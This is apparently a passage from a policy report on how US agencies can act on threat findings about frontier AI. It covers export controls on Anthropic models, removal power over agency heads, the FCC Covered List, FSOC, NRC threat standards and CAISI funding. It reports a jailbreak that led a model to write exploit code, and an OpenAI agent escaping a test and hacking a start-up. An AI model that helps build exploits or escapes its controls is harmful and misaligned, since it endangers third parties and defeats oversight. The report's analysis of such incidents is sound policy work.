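The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, by then outside the administration, called the result a working cyber weapon. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and argued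 that recalling models over such a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government published no evidence against it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

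BIS has often sent these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter applied to foreigners everywhere, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called unprecedented. It is hard to see how a risk involving Chinese or Russian military intelligence justifies cutting off civilians in countries such as Canada.

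The larger legal problem was whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer gets no underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user gets only answers and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

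The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. If enough answers can transfer the technology, access looks more like an export. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein also suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberattack tool. But the letter was about the models and did not mention particular answers.

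On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

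The controls lasted 18 days. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Lutnick's final letter cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and reserved the right to bring the controls back. The June 2 order had only invited companies to cooperate on future releases, but the department used an export letter to get a promise of cooperation from Anthropic.

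No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Without a ruling, the department can use the same theory again, and the next company to receive a letter won't know whether the letter is lawful.

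The most forceful American action against a frontier model in 2026, an "is informed" letter from BIS, did not come out of a threat review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Export license applications normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but "is informed" letters don't require their sign-off. When a congresswoman asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was CAISI's job.

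Another member asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. This makes the framework look less voluntary. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that on June 26 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI may have agreed anyway, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight.

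BIS stretched the same statute again in the fall, this time to restrict access to computer chips. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they seemed free to rent time on them in data centers elsewhere in Asia. On November 19 BIS issued an interim rule against this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS maintains its older rules had prohibited such rentals since 2023.

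BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which passed the House in January but has not become law. BIS's announcement described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Security officials can evidently tell a narrower regulator how to interpret its own statute, but their interpretation does not bind the courts. A judge might well ask why BIS supported a bill to give it a power it now claims it already had.

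Still, BIS can do this with much less legal risk than most regulators. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual public-comment requirements and from ordinary judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that BIS acted entirely outside its statute or violated the Constitution.

### More control over independent agencies

Until recently, the head of an independent agency could disagree with a White House review and not act on it. Trump sought to change this in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025). Independent agencies must now send significant proposed and final rules to the White House for review before publishing them. Their chairs must also consult White House policy offices regularly and submit strategic plans for approval.

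Section 7 binds every employee of the executive branch to the president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law. They may not take a contrary position in a rule or a lawsuit without permission. If Trump decided that an existing consumer protection law covered the release of unsafe AI models, the FTC's lawyers would have to argue that it did.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court gave Trump a way to enforce all this. He had fired two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He cited none of the causes the statute required and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises that power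 on his behalf. The Court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

The ruling is broad, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the Court declined to define the limits of executive power and did not settle whether the president can directly fire lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint.

The Federal Reserve's protection is also less secure than early summaries suggested. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave in place an injunction that keeps Fed governor Lisa Cook in office while her case continues. Ballotpedia notes that whether Trump can eventually remove her for cause will depend partly on the facts. Executive Order 14215 exempts the Fed's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks.

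A president can now press independent agencies to act on a review they might once have ignored. If the task force recommends in February that the FTC pursue AI companies that exaggerate their security, Trump can insist on it and replace commissioners who refuse. But if the FTC tried to use a consumer protection law to license frontier models, section 7 would bind only the FTC's own lawyers. Under *Loper Bright*, the judge would decide what the law meant. The FTC would also need to collect evidence and take comments before issuing a rule, just as it did when its commissioners were protected from removal.

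A president can also use control over regulators to stop them from acting. A commission that wanted stricter AI rules than the White House did would now have to get them past White House reviewers, and its members could lose their jobs for trying. The present task force is supposed to consider the costs of excessive regulation, so the president is at least as likely to stop a regulator as to push one to act.

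The Court has also been reducing the agency powers that the president now controls. Apart from *Loper Bright*, it had already limited agencies' authority to decide complaints before in-house judges, according to Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials*.

Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by taking powers away from commissions or by requiring a supermajority of commissioners to approve important actions. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, warned that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take powers back. He and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have granted such broad powers if commissioners had not been protected from removal. If they are right, lawmakers who distrust a president will be more reluctant to create a strong AI regulator, even if the next review finds serious threats.

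### An example: AI models that can break into banks

Suppose a threat review finds that frontier models can break into bank software without human help. That finding would matter to BIS, the FTC, CAISI and a bank regulator such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the Treasury that supervises national banks.

| | At once | After rulemaking | Only with a new statute |
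|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Require a developer to get a license before sending a model's weights abroad, and perhaps before giving foreigners access | Put all models above a certain capability on the export control list | Restrict Americans' use of a model inside the United States |
| FTC | Investigate developers, and sue any that misled customers about safeguards | Tighten security rules for lenders that are not banks | License models or require testing before release |
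| OCC | Inspect banks and order unsafe ones to fix their systems | Set binding deadlines for repairing software | Regulate a developer that does no business with banks |
| CAISI | Test models if their developers agree, and publish advice | Nothing, because it cannot write binding rules | Demand access to a model or block its release |

BIS could act fastest against a model, but the review would have to contain facts that fit its legal grounds. One of the two grounds for the Anthropic letter concerns foreign military intelligence, so evidence that Russian intelligence officers were likely to use the model would help BIS much more than evidence about ordinary thieves. A general rule would take longer than a letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put such models in a temporary category on its control list, so that every developer would at least know where the threshold was. Neither a letter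 nor a rule would address purely domestic crime, such as an American robbing an American bank.

The FTC would have a straightforward case if a developer had falsely advertised that its model would refuse to help with hacking. It would be harder to argue that releasing the model was an unfair practice in itself. The FTC would have to show that the release was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the model's benefits did not outweigh. The review might supply good evidence of injury, but a model that many millions of people use for ordinary work has large benefits too. The FTC also couldn't order the banks to improve their security, because Congress excluded banks from the agency's main consumer protection power.

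The OCC is in the best legal position of the four. Congress gave it broad power to stop unsafe or unsound banking practices, and whether a bank's security is unsafe is largely a factual question, so a review could help answer it. Examiners could start asking banks about the problem as soon as the review came out. They would also have some help from the June order, in which Trump told CISA to make it easier for community banks to get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Under a 1962 law, the OCC can also examine companies that perform certain services for banks, which might include a developer whose model a bank relied on. It has no comparable power over a developer whose model is used only by attackers.

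CAISI would probably understand the danger better than the other three, but it could do the least about it directly. It could still influence BIS, as its tests of Anthropic's safeguards may have done in June. If CAISI found that a developer had fixed the problem, BIS would have a good reason to withdraw its letter to that developer. That possibility would give a developer facing a letter a good reason to let CAISI run tests.

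None of these agencies could make a developer install an off switch. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Democratic Representative Ted Lieu and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked a start-up. The bill would let CISA order frontier developers to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, CyberScoop reports. Even under the bill, an OCC examiner who wanted a developer to install a switch would need to persuade CISA to order it.

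## When must a regulator act on another body's threat finding?

Congress can pass a statute that requires a regulator to respond to another body's threat finding. These statutes differ mostly in how much choice they leave the regulator. The FCC has to act on certain findings about communications equipment. A financial regulator can reject a recommendation from a council of its peers if it explains why. The NRC only has to consider what intelligence agencies know about terrorists before deciding how strong nuclear plants' defenses must be.

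### Must act: the FCC's Covered List

Congress wrote the strictest of these triggers into the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019*, at a time when lawmakers were worried about Chinese equipment in American phone networks. The FCC must publish a list, known as the Covered List, of communications equipment and services that pose an "unacceptable risk" to national security or to Americans' safety. It must add a product "if and only if" the product has certain capabilities, such as disrupting a network remotely, and one of four sources supports the listing:

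- an interagency body in the executive branch with appropriate national security expertise
- the Commerce Department, acting under a 2019 executive order on technology supply chains
- Congress itself, in a 2018 defense law aimed at Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies
- an appropriate national security agency

The FCC must rely "solely" on these sources. It can't add a product on its own evidence or leave one off because it finds a source's evidence weak. If the source reverses its finding, the FCC must remove the product unless another source still supports the listing.

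At first, a listing mainly stopped phone companies from spending certain federal subsidies on the listed products. In 2021 the U.S. Congress also told the FCC to stop approving listed equipment. Most electronic devices emit some radio energy and need the FCC's approval before sale in the United States, so a listing now keeps new models off the American market.

For several years the list named particular companies, but that changed with drones. In a defense law enacted on December 23, 2024, Congress gave security agencies one year to decide whether equipment from two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel, posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency decided in time, the FCC had to list the equipment anyway, so officials could not protect the companies by missing the deadline, as they often can when Congress sets one.

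The White House convened an interagency body, which sent the FCC its determination on December 21, 2025, two days before the deadline. The body found an unacceptable risk in every drone and critical drone component made in any foreign country, not just in the two companies' products. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the determination did not name DJI or Autel, although it covered their equipment by citing the defense law. The body was worried about surveillance, stolen data and attacks on events such as the World Cup, but it also argued that the United States needed its own drone industry.

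FCC staff updated the list the next day, without a vote by the commissioners. They concluded in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) that the commission was "required" to do so and had no discretion to refuse. But even a regulator with no say in whether a threat exists has to decide whether the finding it received is the kind the law requires. The defense law called for a finding by a national security agency, and this one came from an interagency body. The staff accepted it because several national security agencies had concurred.

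The security agencies soon started to make exceptions. On January 7 the Pentagon sent a new determination that exempted two groups of drones for a year. One group was the drones on its own list of vetted models, and the other was those that count as American under federal purchasing rules. The FCC exempted both groups the same day, according to *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026), and the exemptions now run until January 2028. The Pentagon had tested the vetted models for security, but it exempted the American ones mainly because they helped build a domestic industry. To qualify as American, a drone generally needs more than 65% of its components, by cost, to be American. That requirement is a sensible way to promote manufacturing, but meeting it doesn't make a drone harder to hack.

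In June, toy drones received an exemption from a ban that *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes as overbroad in its original form. The FCC could not have narrowed the ban alone, because a regulator that must accept another body's finding has to follow it, including any mistakes, until someone else corrects them.

The FCC added three more categories to its list in 2026. It received a determination about foreign-made home routers on Friday, March 20, and listed them on Monday, according to Mondaq's *FCC Expands Covered List To Include Foreign-Produced Routers*. On July 27 the White House's interagency body sent determinations about advanced robots and about power inverters, which connect equipment such as solar panels to the grid. The FCC had listed both by the next day (FCC 2026). Mondaq's *Tip Of The Spear* says the FCC usually lists equipment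 by the next business day after a determination.

The 2019 act doesn't require this speed. Congress told the FCC only to update the list "periodically", and in 2024 the commission took about a month to act on a Commerce Department finding against Kaspersky, a Russian software company. The recent listings have been quick because the White House and the FCC's leaders wanted the same thing. A less enthusiastic commission could probably take weeks without breaking the law.

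The FCC also has discretion over products it approved before they went on the list. To stop further imports of those products, its staff must ask for public comments and consider the economic effects. The staff proposed such a ban for older entries on the list in March 2026 and adopted it in June, so the step that required judgment took three months instead of a day. In July, the staff proposed a similar ban on foreign drones it called "military-grade", including drones built for synchronized light shows.

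### Who decides, and whom can a company sue?

A manufacturer that wants to sell a listed type of product can apply for conditional approval. The Pentagon can decide these applications, and in most categories so can the Department of Homeland Security. Applicants must describe their owners and suppliers and submit a plan for moving production to the United States. By late November, 71 companies had received approvals and promised a combined $4.4 billion of investment, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026).

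In effect, the security agencies are using the FCC's powers to run a licensing system. The agencies and the FCC may also be less separate than the statute suggests. FCC chairman Brendan Carr emphasized that the commission acts on other agencies' determinations, but added that "we participate to some extent" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*).

The FCC can use its own rules to add to the consequences of a listing. Since October 13, it has refused to approve some devices merely because they contain chips or similar components from a listed company, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Neenan reports that trade groups have opposed a July proposal to block more kinds of components, arguing that neither the FCC nor any other agency had identified a specific threat that justified it.

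A company that disputes a listing will struggle to get a court to review it. In January 2026, DJI asked the FCC's staff to reconsider its listing, and in February it petitioned a federal appeals court. DJI (2026) argued that the commission had exceeded its statutory authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment. Government lawyers replied in *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that no court could hear the case yet, because the staff had not finished reconsidering and the commissioners had not reviewed the staff's decision. DJI answered that the listing was already final. The dispute matters because a listing takes effect immediately, while the commissioners have no particular deadline for hearing an appeal.

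If DJI gets a hearing, the FCC can argue that it had no choice. The decision lay with members of a temporary group convened by the White House, and it is unclear how a company would sue them. The main statute on judicial review covers agencies, and the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency.

Courts have been more willing to review the FCC's own decisions. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the listing of cameras from Hikvision and Dahua because Congress had made the finding. But the court rejected the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" as too broad. That definition determined how many uses of the cameras the ban covered.

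Judges may also have to review classified evidence. DJI is on a separate Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit told a lower court in August 2026 to reconsider that listing. The lower court had relied only on unclassified material to conclude that DJI contributes to China's defense industry, and the appeals judges found no public explanation of why the Pentagon believed this.

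The top Republican and top Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FCC now want to limit the Covered List. Neenan reports that their bill would restrict bans to equipment from companies controlled by foreign adversaries and let Congress reverse new additions.

### Must act or explain: the Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after a crisis in which no regulator had been responsible for the financial system as a whole. The Treasury secretary chairs the council. Its other voting members are an insurance expert and the heads of eight financial agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

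Under section 120 of the act, the council can recommend stricter standards for a financial activity if it finds that the activity could spread serious problems through the financial system. It must first consult the regulators concerned and ask for public comment. Once it issues a final recommendation, the regulator has to adopt the recommended standards, adopt similar ones that the council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it won't. The council must tell Congress what the regulator did.

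A regulator can therefore refuse, but it must give its reasons on the record. This duty is formally weak, but the council's one serious attempt to use it, on money market funds, suggests it can still be effective.

Money market funds buy short-term debt and usually keep their share price at one dollar, so many investors treat them like bank accounts. In September 2008 a large fund that held debt from the failed bank Lehman Brothers could no longer pay a full dollar per share. Investors pulled roughly $300 billion out of similar funds within days, and the Treasury had to guarantee the industry. The SEC tightened its rules in 2010. Its chair, Mary Schapiro, wanted to go further but gave up in August 2012 because three of the five commissioners opposed her plan.

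Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner took the matter to the council a month later. He urged its members to use section 120 and to prepare other measures in case the SEC still refused, including putting funds under the Federal Reserve's supervision. In November the council voted unanimously, with Schapiro in favor, to publish three options:

1. Let the share price float with the value of the fund's holdings.
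2. Keep the price at a dollar but make funds hold a buffer of up to 1% against losses, and delay repayment of a small part of large investors' money.
3. Keep the price at a dollar with a 3% buffer, possibly combined with other protections.

The council added that it did not expect to issue a final recommendation if the SEC went ahead with meaningful reforms of its own. The SEC proposed reforms in June 2013, this time unanimously, and adopted them in July 2014 by three votes to two. Funds that held corporate debt and served institutional investors had to let their prices float, and funds could charge fees or temporarily block withdrawals in a crisis. The council never issued its final recommendation, so the 90-day period never began.

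The council probably deserves some of the credit, but not all of it. Some of the reluctant commissioners had wanted more evidence, and the SEC's economists published a long study for them two weeks after the council's vote. The SEC also had a new chair by the time it proposed the rules. But commissioners who had blocked a proposal in August knew by November that they might have to defend their refusal in writing, and that the Federal Reserve might take over some of their work.

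The SEC also kept control of the details. When the pandemic hit in March 2020, investors rushed to pull their money from the same kind of fund, partly because they feared that the funds would block withdrawals. In 2023, the SEC removed the provision that allowed this. A regulator's expertise is the main argument for letting it adapt a recommendation, but some of the SEC's adaptations made the danger worse.

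Geithner's threat to involve the Federal Reserve relied on section 113, a much stronger power. It lets the council decide, by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary, that trouble at a particular financial company would threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve must then supervise the company, on top of any regulator it already has. Unlike a section 120 recommendation, this finding has legal effect by itself. If Congress doubts that a narrower regulator will respond to a warning, it can write the law so that the warning brings in a different regulator.

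The council designated MetLife, a large insurer, in December 2014, and MetLife sued. In March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, struck down the designation. She found that the council had assumed MetLife was in financial trouble and asked what would follow, although its earlier guidance said it would assess how likely a company was to get into such trouble. She also found that it had not properly estimated the losses other firms would suffer, and she faulted it for refusing to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, and by the end of that year the council had released the three other companies it had designated under section 113.

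MetLife got a full hearing on whether the finding was reasonable, which DJI has struggled to get. Section 113 gives a company 30 days to challenge its designation in a district court, and the council had to defend its reasoning there because it had made the decision itself. Collyer's ruling also shows that a body can weaken its own case by promising a method and then not following it. If a future AI statute required published criteria for dangerous models, developers would check every finding against them.

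### Must consider: the attack a nuclear plant has to resist

The NRC requires nuclear plants to be able to defeat a specified attack, called the design basis threat. The specification covers details such as the number of attackers, their weapons, the size of a truck bomb and any help from an employee. These details are secret, but the NRC's public rules describe the threat in general terms. The NRC tests the plants' guards with mock attacks at least every three years.

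The NRC's threat assessment staff review reports from intelligence and law enforcement agencies to see what terrorists around the world have shown they can do. They recommend changes in the security standard for nuclear plants to the commissioners, who decide whether to make them. The intelligence agencies supply evidence but do not set the standard, which can be lower than the threat they describe. Under a rule from 1967, plants do not have to defend themselves against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign army. The commissioners also consider what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to handle, and leave larger attacks to the government.

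After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered nuclear plants to add security measures in February 2002 and issued a tougher design basis threat in April 2003. Plants had until October 2004 to comply, more than three years after the attacks, even though it was clear that terrorists had become more dangerous than the old design basis threat assumed. The change was expensive, and plants needed time to hire guards and build barriers.

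The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the process in March 2006 and found it generally logical. The number of attackers in the new standard was close to what the threat staff had first recommended, but other parts of the standard differed more from their recommendations. The staff had sent a draft to the nuclear industry, which objected to some of the weapons in it, and the staff then changed some of their recommendations. NRC officials told GAO that the staff made these changes after further analysis of the intelligence.

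GAO did not disprove this explanation. It criticized the changes because they *appeared* to reflect what the industry thought it could afford to defend against, when the staff were supposed to be assessing terrorists. It recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments. It also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force should have to resist, and recommended that they write some.

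GAO wanted to keep judgments about cost separate from judgments about the threat, which is a useful distinction. A regulator can reasonably decline to require a defense because of its cost, but an analyst shouldn't conclude from that cost that terrorists don't have the weapon. When the two judgments are mixed, readers of the finished standard can't tell whether a weapon was left out because it is unlikely or because defending against it is expensive.

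In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress had already given the NRC 18 months to revise the design basis threat by rulemaking. The Act listed twelve factors that the commissioners had to consider, including suicide attacks, cyberattacks, several coordinated teams of attackers, and attacks from the air. The NRC approved the new rule in January 2007. The rule added cyberattacks but did not require plants to defend themselves against a hijacked airliner, because the NRC considered that a job for the military and aviation security.

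Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, challenged the omission in court. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the rule because the NRC had considered attacks from the air and given adequate reasons for leaving them out. A duty to consider a threat can directly achieve little more than preventing a regulator from ignoring it. The regulator may examine the threat carefully and then do nothing. Still, in the same year, the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to analyze the effects of a large aircraft hitting them.

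| | FCC's Covered List | Section 120 of Dodd-Frank | Design basis threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | Security agencies, interagency bodies, Commerce or Congress | The Financial Stability Oversight Council | NRC staff, using other agencies' intelligence |
| Who acts | The FCC | The regulator responsible for the activity | The NRC's commissioners |
| Discretion | Almost none over the listing itself | May refuse, with written reasons | Wide, after considering the evidence |
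| Deadline | None in the 2019 act; usually one business day in practice | 90 days to explain a refusal | 18 months for the 2007 rule; none for routine updates |
| Court review | Delayed for staff listings, and the finding is hard to reach | Mostly of the rule the regulator adopts | Of the final rule and the reasons for it |

### Is there a trigger for frontier models?

No federal statute in force requires a regulator to restrict a frontier model inside the United States because another body has found it dangerous. The NSA director's designation of a covered frontier model comes from an executive order and leads only to a voluntary process. However, several existing requirements to act on another body's finding come close to covering AI.

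Export law comes closest to requiring a regulator to act on another body's threat finding. Under the 2018 provision that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, the president must run an interagency process to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Once officials in that process identify one, the department must put "appropriate" controls on its export, normally including a license requirement for countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. If they identified models above a certain level of hacking ability, the department would have to control the export of those models. But the officials must allow public comment first, and the controls would cover only exports.

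The Covered List already applies to some products that contain AI. Morrison Foerster notes that its definition of an advanced robot includes machines controlled by AI models. An interagency body might try to list a foreign chatbot too. The 2019 act's limit to equipment and services essential to advanced communications might not prevent this, since the FCC has listed power inverters under the same wording. But a listing would achieve very little, because it blocks radio approvals and certain subsidies, neither of which a company needs to release a chatbot.

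The Financial Stability Oversight Council could recommend standards for how banks use frontier models, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could require nuclear plants to resist hackers who use AI. Neither could impose a duty on the model's developer. The European Union has gone further by letting a panel of independent scientists formally alert the European Commission to a dangerous model.

Congress has the power to require a US regulator to act on another body's threat finding, but the law would be difficult to draft. Since *Field v. Clark* in 1892, the Supreme Court has allowed laws whose effects depend on an official's later finding of fact.

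Lawmakers would first have to define the finding. The phrase "unacceptable risk" would never go out of date, but the drone case shows how broadly officials can interpret it. A narrower test would describe something a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended bank network without human help. But models improve quickly, so a capability that only one model has in January may be common by December, and a regulator would then be restricting one company for something that all its competitors could do. Congress could reduce this problem by making findings expire unless officials renew them, as the Pentagon's first exemptions for drones were due to do after a year.

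The statute would also have to name someone to make the finding. The NSA director is an obvious choice for hacking but a strange one for biology, so Congress might need to name more than one official. Congress would be wise to follow GAO's advice and have a different office hear from the industry. Whoever makes the finding also needs access to the model. If testing stayed voluntary, a developer could avoid the trigger by declining the test.

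Congress solved a similar problem in the drone law by requiring the FCC to list DJI's equipment if no agency reached a decision. For AI, the equivalent rule would treat a model as dangerous until it was tested. That would give developers a strong reason to cooperate, but it would amount to a licensing scheme, which the Trump administration has ruled out under its June order. A power to demand access for testing would be less drastic.

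The FCC's duty to act on another body's finding is easy to write because the commission already approves devices before they go on sale and only has to refuse approval. No agency approves AI models, so a duty to act on a finding would achieve little unless Congress first gave some regulator new authority over developers.

A duty to act or explain seems to suit most AI findings better, because the people who find a danger will not always know the right response. If a model can hack banks, the right response might be a delay, better safeguards, a warning to banks or nothing at all. A strict duty to act makes more sense where Congress can specify the response in advance. Congress could, for instance, require CISA to warn the operators of power grids and water systems within a day. Such a duty would also work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the government can no longer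 restrict the model but can still protect its likely targets.

The 90-day deadline was reasonable for money market funds, which had been a known problem for four years, but it would be slow for a frontier model that a company planned to release next month. Congress could allow a temporary restriction within days and require a full explanation later, as long as the restriction ended automatically if the regulator failed to provide one.

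The developer also needs a way to challenge the finding itself, not only the regulator's response to it. Section 113 is a better model than the Covered List because it gives a company a short period to sue and requires the body that made the finding to defend it. Judges would need to see classified test results, and the developer's lawyers might need security clearances. This would be slower and more awkward than a next-day listing. But the body making the finding would know that a judge might read its evidence, which should discourage findings as broad as the one about every foreign drone.

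## Can a review change a regulator's budget?

Congress can order a regulator to act on a threat finding without funding the work, and a review can't provide the money itself. Warnings about frontier models have become much stronger since 2024. Yet the budget of CAISI, the center that tests these models, stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

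### From request to spending

A federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and takes its name from the calendar year in which it ends. Money for an agency normally goes through five steps.

1. **Request.** Agencies send their proposals to OMB, usually in September. OMB revises them, and the president's budget is due in Congress by the first Monday in February. A review has its most direct influence here, because the president can read it and change the request.
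2. **Authorization.** Congress passes a law that sets up a program and often names a sum for it. The committees that write these laws specialize in the subject, so they are a natural audience for a review.
3. **Appropriation.** Different committees divide a fixed total among many agencies. Reviewers can make their case, but so can everyone else who wants money from the same bill.
4. **Apportionment.** A review might affect when OMB releases the money, or on what conditions.
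5. **Spending.** The agency hires people and signs contracts. A review can change which work comes first, as long as the work fits the purpose of the appropriation.

A president who accepts a review's advice still needs Congress to approve the budget, and Congress often disregards presidents' requests. Trump asked for a 57% cut to the National Science Foundation's budget in fiscal 2026. Congress cut it only from $9.1 billion to $8.8 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

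### CAISI's $10 million

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. For fiscal 2026, congressional negotiators directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Because the $10 million is only a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI $4 million and still followed the instruction.

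The negotiators put these sums in an explanatory statement that accompanies the act, not in the act itself. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that such statements do not legally bind an agency when Congress has given it a lump sum. Agencies nearly always follow them anyway, because the same committees will decide their budgets the next year.

In April 2026, President Trump proposed a larger budget for CAISI. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the increase at about $16 million, which would bring the budget to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and another $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, with an emphasis on free speech and "American values". The request also included 34 new positions for AI work. Trump made the request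 two months before his June order and six months before he announced the task force, so neither prompted it.

In the same request, he proposed to cut NIST as a whole by more than half, to $854 million. Most of that reduction comes from dropping one-time projects that members of Congress had added. But he also wanted to cut $19 million from NIST's work on biotechnology measurement and standards, more than he wanted to add to CAISI. Much of that work may have nothing to do with weapons, but the cut is still awkward for an administration whose task force has since made biosecurity a priority.

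The House Appropriations Committee's *H. R. 8845* (2026) would provide $1 billion for NIST's research account, compared with the $729 million the president requested. The bill's paragraph on that account does not mention CAISI, so even a large increase for NIST would not guarantee CAISI any of the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses general support for AI research at NIST and two other science agencies. Neither bill has become law.

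Congress has been much more willing to spend on BIS, the export-control bureau. Its budget was $235 million in fiscal 2026, and Trump asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The House committee agreed to the full amount, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed about $414 million. Either increase would be more than fifteen times CAISI's entire budget. The request came before BIS restricted Anthropic's models, so lawmakers weren't rewarding it for that. They probably agreed with the president that export controls matter, and it is much easier to get money for something that Congress and the president already want.

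### Why authorization is not money

The figure CAISI's supporters mention most often is $100 million a year, which comes from a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan released the draft two days after Trump's June order to collect comments before introducing a bill. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would authorize that sum for fiscal 2027 through 2029.

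The bill that did get through a committee, H.R. 9363, is smaller. It would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed, but he also put off choosing a number.

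Members agreed more easily on giving CAISI more work. A list of amendments from the House Science Committee shows that they voted by voice to have it assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

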